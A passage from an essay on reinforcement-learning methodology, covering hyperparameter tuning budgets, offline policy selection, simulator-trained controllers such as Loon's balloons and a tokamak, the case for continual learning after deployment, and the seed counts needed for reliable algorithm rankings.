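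The second version matched the default settings but didn't beat them. The first sometimes beat them, for instance when SAC tuned only its learning rate on HalfCheetah. Other researchers had most likely tuned the defaults on well-known benchmarks, so matching them is a better result than it may seem. A fairer test would use an unfamiliar environment. Hakhverdyan built one, an endless grid world of flowers and thorns, where SAC found nearly optimal settings without resets while PPO did little better than random behaviour.

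The second version also shows a limit of Tang and Zhang's bound, which applies only to search methods that can't share data between settings. SAC can learn from experience collected under earlier settings, so its search doesn't need an entirely new set of data for each one. PPO learns mainly from fresh data, so it can reuse less.

Online tuning still requires the designer to set the length of each trial, the share of the lifetime spent searching, the range of each hyperparameter and the drop in performance that triggers a return to older weights. Trials of 500,000 steps worked slightly better than trials of 200,000 when the agent started over each time, and slightly worse when it didn't. These choices can carry designer bias, but they are few, and a reader can see how much performance the agent lost to the search.

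### Budgets for agents that learn from recordings

Offline reinforcement learning trains an agent on recorded data, usually because trial and error would be too risky or expensive. Agents with different hyperparameter settings can be trained on the same recordings, as in supervised learning. But researchers commonly choose between the trained policies by running them in the real environment or its simulator, which requires the interaction that offline training is supposed to avoid.

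Kurenkov and Kolesnikov (2021), in *Showing Your Offline Reinforcement Learning Work*, suggest reporting performance for a range of budgets, where the budget is the number of policies a user can try. They estimate the expected score of the best of b randomly chosen policies from runs the researcher has already made. If three policies score 10, 20 and 60, for example, the expected best is 30 with one try, about 47 with two and 60 with all three.

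They applied this to published results for Hopper. A dash means that the original researchers hadn't tried that many settings.

| Algorithm | 1 policy | 3 policies | 8 policies | 30 policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 1,794 | 2,179 | – | – |
| CQL | 1,773 | 2,072 | 2,391 | 2,832 |
| PLAS | 1,475 | 1,996 | 2,316 | – |
| CRR | 1,013 | 1,477 | 1,636 | – |
| BREMEN | 883 | 1,318 | 1,691 | – |

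A conventional table would show scores of 2,832 for CQL and 2,179 for behaviour cloning, but would omit that CQL had 30 tries and behaviour cloning only three. With three tries each, behaviour cloning is ahead. The ranking of CRR and BREMEN also reverses as the budget grows. Plotting the expected best score against the number of tries needs no new runs, so any researcher who has saved the results of a search could do it, including for agents that learn online. The calculation assumes that each policy's score is accurate. If the scores are noisy, maximisation bias will inflate the expected best.

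Jackson, Berdica and colleagues (2025), in *A Clean Slate for Offline RL*, deal with this by counting single test episodes instead of policies. They define a method as an algorithm together with a range for each hyperparameter, which must stay the same for every dataset. They train 20 policies with settings drawn at random from these ranges and record each policy's scores over many episodes. Then they repeatedly simulate a user who has eight of these policies and must choose one.

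The simulated user follows a bandit algorithm, a rule for dividing trials between options with uncertain rewards. Each trial reveals the score of one episode. After each trial, the researchers record the true average score of the policy that looks best, so a lucky episode can influence the choice but can't inflate the reported score. Averaging over 500 simulations gives a curve of performance against the number of test episodes.

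None of the ten earlier algorithms tested did well on all nine datasets. ReBRAC was best at some budget on five datasets and IQL on four. Outside the simulated walking tasks, three algorithms that learn a model of the environment never ranked higher than sixth and did not beat behaviour cloning. These three had originally been tested only on simulated bodies, and the hyperparameter ranges came from those original papers.

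More testing didn't always lead to a better choice. On one Hopper dataset, some ReBRAC policies had a lower average score than the best ones but occasionally scored higher in a single episode. A user who tried each policy only once could easily pick one of these, so the chosen policy's performance dipped before it rose with more testing. An accounting method based on the assumption that scores are accurate would miss this effect.

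The budget covers only test episodes, not the computation used to train the policies. It also leaves out what the designers have already learned from the datasets. Jackson and colleagues used their results to design a new algorithm, TD3-AWR, which combines parts of ReBRAC and IQL, and then tested it on the same nine datasets. TD3-AWR beat ReBRAC at every budget on six of the nine. The simulated user had the same budget for both algorithms, but only TD3-AWR's designers had seen the earlier results before designing their algorithm.

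### Reporting in 2026

Some researchers have begun to use this method. *Latent Representation Alignment for Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes curves for a new algorithm, LAVL, and an older one, HIQL, on six datasets with up to 200 test evaluations. *Escaping Path Mirages in Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies it to a new algorithm, BGP, with 60 settings on one maze dataset. BGP's success rate reached 80% after 35 evaluations and 84% after 200, so a user with a small budget would lose little. Curves for both a new algorithm and an older one are more useful than a curve for the new one alone, because they show whether the new algorithm's lead depends on the budget.

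Advice for the wider field is less specific. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats tuning as part of the method and asks researchers to give every algorithm "a comparable opportunity to perform well". It doesn't specify whether to compare settings, steps or hours of computing. In *RL Researchers Need to Distinguish Between Solving Simulators and Using Simulators as a Proxy*, Vandergrift, Elelimy and White (2026) base the choice of measure on what the simulator is for. For a researcher who only wants the best policy for a simulator, they recommend reporting total computation. If the simulator stands in for a real deployment, they put more weight on the reward the agent collects while learning and on how much experience it needs. They list grid search over parallel copies only as a technique for solving simulators.

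These examples suggest that adoption is scattered and there is no common standard. Publishing the score of every run in the search, along with the ranges, seeds and number of steps, would be more useful than agreeing on a single measure. Readers could then calculate hyperparameter sensitivity over the environments they care about, or the expected score for the number of settings they have the compute to try. Jordan and colleagues pointed out in 2020 that researchers already collect most of this data when they tune, but report only the tuned runs.

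## When is tuning over the full lifetime the right thing to do?

The resources a search needs matter less to someone who has them and needs to run the search only once. An engineer planning a wastewater plant may want the best controller that a search of her simulator can find, so that she can judge the design before anyone builds it. Vandergrift and colleagues give this as an example of what they call solving a simulator. Lifetime tuning suits her well because failed runs do no damage and she can discard them.

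Whether tuning over the full lifetime suits a research paper depends on what the researchers want to know. They may ask how well an algorithm can perform at its best, how well it will perform for someone who can't search for good hyperparameters, or why it behaves as it does.

| Question | Suitable procedure | What lifetime tuning contributes |
|---|---|---|
| How well can it do at its best? | A wide search over full runs, then fresh seeds | A good answer, within the range searched |
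| How well will it do for someone who can't search? | A published setting, a choice based on early data, or a search within the agent's own run | A score this user probably won't reach |
| Why does it behave as it does? | Changing one thing at a time and reporting every result | A setting that works, without the reason |

Critics of lifetime tuning need it too, since only a thorough search can support a claim that an algorithm fails at a task. When DQN collapsed in Catch after one-percent tuning, the lifetime-tuned DQN showed that the algorithm could do better with other hyperparameter values. Without that comparison, we couldn't rule out that the network was too small for the game.

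Measuring an algorithm at its best becomes misleading when readers use the result to predict how it will perform for someone who can't tune it. Vandergrift and colleagues imagine a researcher who has designed an algorithm for learning in deployment and tests it in VizDoom, a simulator based on a shooting game. Her baseline is Rainbow, which she tunes as its inventors did. For each sensitive hyperparameter, she tries a range of values, restarting the game and running it for a million steps each time, and keeps the best. Rainbow itself needs no special access to the simulator, but her search does, because no real deployment lets her restart the world or undo the harm from a bad setting. She is therefore comparing an algorithm meant to learn in a single lifetime with a baseline whose hyperparameters were chosen using many.

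The purpose also changes how to read a learning curve. Vandergrift and colleagues show one in which the return climbs and later falls. This is a good result for someone solving a simulator, who can save the policy at its peak and use that, but a failure for someone who wants an agent to keep learning in a plant.

### Agents that learn first and work later

Mesbahi and colleagues object that choosing hyperparameters to suit an agent's whole lifetime is "only possible in simulators". This objection has little force when all the learning happens in a simulator. According to the survey *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026), robotics engineers commonly train a policy in simulation and then deploy it on the physical machine. If they freeze the policy at deployment, the learning rate has no further effect, so the lifetime that matters for tuning is the training run, which the designer can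 repeat.

Loon, a company that supplied internet access from balloons until 2021, worked this way. Its balloons could only move up or down, so they steered by finding a height where the wind blew in a useful direction. *Drifting Efficiently Through the Stratosphere Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Candido, 2020) describes how Loon and Google trained a controller on tens of millions of simulated flight hours. Almost all the computation happened before the flight, because in the air the system only had to feed its latest observations through the trained network, minute by minute.

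After a first trial over Peru in 2019, the team flew a revised controller over the Pacific for 39 days, or nearly 3,000 flight hours. The task was to stay within 50 km of a fixed point, in a region where Loon's older, hand-designed system was known to do very well. The learned controller kept the balloons in range more often than that system and used less power. *Autonomous navigation of stratospheric balloons using reinforcement learning*, by Bellemare, Candido and colleagues, also reports that the controller coped with natural variation in stratospheric winds. A frozen policy can evidently handle a changing world if it can observe the changes and was trained on similar ones.

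The second example comes from nuclear fusion, where a ring-shaped vessel called a tokamak holds hot plasma in place with magnetic fields. In *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*, Degrave, Felici and colleagues (2022) trained a policy to set the voltages of 19 magnetic coils 10,000 times a second. Training used 5,000 parallel copies of a simulator and generally took one to three days. They then ran the policy on a real tokamak in Switzerland without adjusting its weights. In a basic test lasting about a second, the typical error was 0.62 kiloamperes in the plasma current and 0.75 cm in the plasma's shape, well within the targets of 5 kiloamperes and 2 cm.

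The simulator also let them compare designs over full training runs. For instance, they tried several versions of the network that judges actions during training. A version with a memory of earlier steps did better than one without, even when the version without was almost five times as large. This is a kind of lifetime tuning. A simulated plasma can hit the wall without harming anything, so it's hard to see what they would have gained by using only the first hundredth of each run.

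A search with this much freedom can still fit the policy to flaws in the simulator, as it did with the cartwheels on HalfCheetah. Degrave and colleagues guarded against this by varying uncertain properties of the plasma during training, within ranges taken from real experiments, and by ending simulated runs that reached conditions the simulator was known to model badly. Their main evidence, though, is the score on the real machine, and lifetime tuning in a simulator is easiest to defend when the reported result comes from outside the simulator.

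Some designers use a simulator to choose an agent that will keep learning after deployment. They build the simulator from past data, run each candidate in it from start to finish, and deploy the one that performs best. *Uncertainty-Aware Selection of Online Algorithms with Simulator Ensembles* (2026) calls this the plug-in rule when the designer relies on a single fitted model. This is lifetime tuning in a simulated lifetime, and the simulator may leave out what matters most. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (2026), a survey of statistical problems in the field, warns that many such simulators generate the next state from the current state and action alone, by rules that never change. A designer who tunes in one of these will learn nothing about how her agent copes when the rules change.

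### Should a deployed agent go on learning?

Behdin and colleagues count the balloon and tokamak controllers among the landmark achievements of reinforcement learning, but they think that freezing a policy usually just postpones the problem. In their view such projects succeeded because the world was stationary or easy to simulate, or because the deployment was too brief or local for much to change. They name four sources of change after deployment:

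- The agent's own actions change its situation. A recommendation system that keeps suggesting one kind of film may alter what its users like.
- The environment changes for outside reasons, such as the seasons, worn machinery or a shift in the market.
- The goals change, for instance when regulators or owners set new priorities.
- Situations arise that nobody met during training, including rare disasters.

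Some of these are stronger arguments against a frozen policy than others. An agent's actions change its situation in every reinforcement-learning problem, and a policy can learn in advance to allow for that if the simulator includes the effect. A frozen policy can also handle outside changes if it can observe them, as when the balloons measured the wind around them. Even a change of goal need not require new learning if the goal is one of the policy's inputs, as the target shape and current were for the tokamak controller. The last source is the strongest argument for continued learning, because designers can't simulate changes they haven't foreseen.

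Behdin and colleagues limit their claim to agents that fall short of the optimum but still get a trustworthy reward signal, a situation they call measurable deployment. A program that plays checkers perfectly doesn't need to keep learning, but they argue that a system that suggests code does, because it constantly encounters unfamiliar code and gets feedback from which suggestions programmers accept.

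Two cases show that learning after deployment can work on a large scale. Cursor Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, and its developers collect user responses and update the model every one and a half to two hours. The system made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. In 2021, the ride-hailing company Lyft introduced an agent that matches drivers with passengers and learns from the results. Lyft credited it with over $30 million in extra revenue a year. Neither set of figures compares the agent with a frozen copy of itself, however, so some of the gain may come from other parts of the new systems.

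The first of five objections that Behdin and colleagues also answer is that deployed systems already adapt, because companies regularly retrain their models. They accept that retraining can count as continual learning if the agent decides when to do it, but object that people usually decide, based on their limited knowledge. This makes the difference between retraining and continual learning smaller than the paper's title, *Deployed Reinforcement Learning should be Continual*, suggests. Cursor Tab, with its regular releases of updated models, looks much like very frequent retraining.

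They respond to the objection that well-trained policies generalise to new conditions by arguing that good preparation speeds up early adaptation but can't cover everything in a long deployment. This is convincing for a controller that runs for years, but much less so for one that runs for a second. They respond to the objection that some tasks never change by pointing out that even a robot arm repeating one movement wears out. But occasional retraining handles slow wear well. They largely concede the objection that rewards may be late, rare or missing after deployment, since their claim covers only agents with a reliable reward signal.

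Behdin and colleagues' answer is weakest on safety. Engineers can test a frozen policy at length before they release it, whereas an agent that keeps learning may later behave in ways nobody tested. Behdin and colleagues reply that a frozen policy becomes unsafe as the world changes, or else needs human intervention, which has its own risks. Both points are true, but they don't show that the learning agent is safer. They themselves advise practitioners to keep a fallback policy ready in case the learner misbehaves.

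They illustrate the argument with a small experiment, Rusting Pendulum, in which an agent swings up a rod while the friction in its hinge grows. One agent learned throughout a run of 250,000 steps. Every 30,000 steps, the researchers saved a copy of its policy and ran the copy without further learning. With no rust, the later copies did as well as the learner. With rust, the copies got worse while the learner kept up.

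The frozen copies had never been trained with the higher friction, though. A designer who expected rust could have trained on many levels of friction, as Degrave and colleagues did with the properties of their plasma, but the experiment doesn't include that stronger baseline. Behdin and colleagues also note that tuning the learning rate for each problem might narrow the gap.

The choice of tuning procedure depends less on who is right in this argument than on whether the agent keeps learning after deployment. If it stops learning before then, the designer can tune over the whole training run, and do so again each time she retrains it. If it keeps learning, its hyperparameters also apply during a period she can't run in advance. Behdin and colleagues therefore want researchers to treat tuning as part of the deployment, in line with Hakhverdyan's proposal.

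### What a reliable ranking costs

A researcher who accepts all this may still lack the resources to run the comparison she wants. The 2024 study by Jordan, White and colleagues put the minimum for reliable confidence intervals at 100 seeds, but it also shows that even 100 seeds can leave much unresolved.

With 100 seeds and equal weight on every environment, the 95% confidence intervals were on average about 0.15 wide, on a scale of roughly 0 to 1. Two algorithms whose scores differ by 0.1 would usually have overlapping intervals. The researchers also tried weights chosen so that no algorithm could come first merely because the weighting favoured it. These weights are fairer, but they widened the intervals to about 0.18. Finding the best algorithm could then take 1,000 seeds or more, unless one was clearly ahead in every environment.

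Excluding tuning, comparing the study's eight algorithms in 14 environments takes 11,200 runs at 100 seeds. If each run took a day, as many do in larger environments, the comparison would take one machine about 31 years, or over 300 years at 1,000 seeds.

The numbers may be somewhat too pessimistic. Jordan, White and colleagues counted an algorithm as a possible winner whenever its interval overlapped the leader's. Testing the difference between two scores directly is less strict and, for two equally noisy averages, needs only about half as many seeds. Even so, 50 seeds is ten times what many well-known papers use.

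The computation required is therefore an objection to ranking algorithms by any tuning procedure, and especially by lifetime tuning, which adds a search made of full-length runs. An engineer who needs one good controller avoids most of that computation, because she can stop when the controller is good enough and doesn't have to prove that its algorithm beats seven others.

### Experiments that explain

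Jordan, White and colleagues recommend controlled experiments, which they call scientific testing. They surveyed papers from NeurIPS 2022, a leading machine-learning conference. Of the 144 papers that weren't mainly theoretical, 131 compared the performance of algorithms and only 51 included an explanatory experiment.

Their exploration examples use a small four-room maze. A goal 10 steps from the start gives a reward of 5, and another 17 steps away gives 10. A third of the time, the agent doesn't move as intended. One version gets an exploration bonus for actions it has rarely tried, again weighted by β. Another starts each episode in a state it has rarely visited.

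The researchers ran six values of β from 0 to 5 and measured how varied the agent's behaviour became, rather than searching for the best β and reporting its score as they would have in an ordinary comparison. A larger β produced more variety, as they had predicted. When β was too small, the agent tended to settle for the nearer goal, and at 5 it practically ignored the goals until the bonus had faded. A user can learn from this what to adjust and in which direction, even in a maze with different rewards, where the best β from this maze would be of little use.

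Another experiment tested whether exploration improves an agent's decisions everywhere or only in the states it often visits. Over 100 runs per method, the agents that started in rarely visited states improved across more of the maze. But none came close to the best possible values, and the researchers suspected this was partly because the step size never shrank. A ranking of the methods would not have revealed that problem.

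Experiments like these avoid one form of designer bias because they study the effect of changing β, so there is no rival algorithm to tune fairly. But the designer still chooses the maze, the measure and the hyperparameters that stay fixed. Jordan, White and colleagues set the step size to a quarter of the probability that a move goes astray, which was their own rule. They fixed the rate of random actions at 0.02 and acknowledge that changing it would affect the results. They say the main effects don't depend on these choices, but they don't report runs with other values.

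The maze also suits the question because it has a poor goal nearby and a better one further off, which is bound to expose an agent that explores too little. A researcher who wanted to make exploration look unimportant could have left out the nearer goal. The bias therefore moves to the choice of experiment, where it is at least easier to challenge. A sceptic can rerun a four-room maze with another layout and other rates of random action using very little computing power, but few people could repeat a comparison that took 31 years of machine time.
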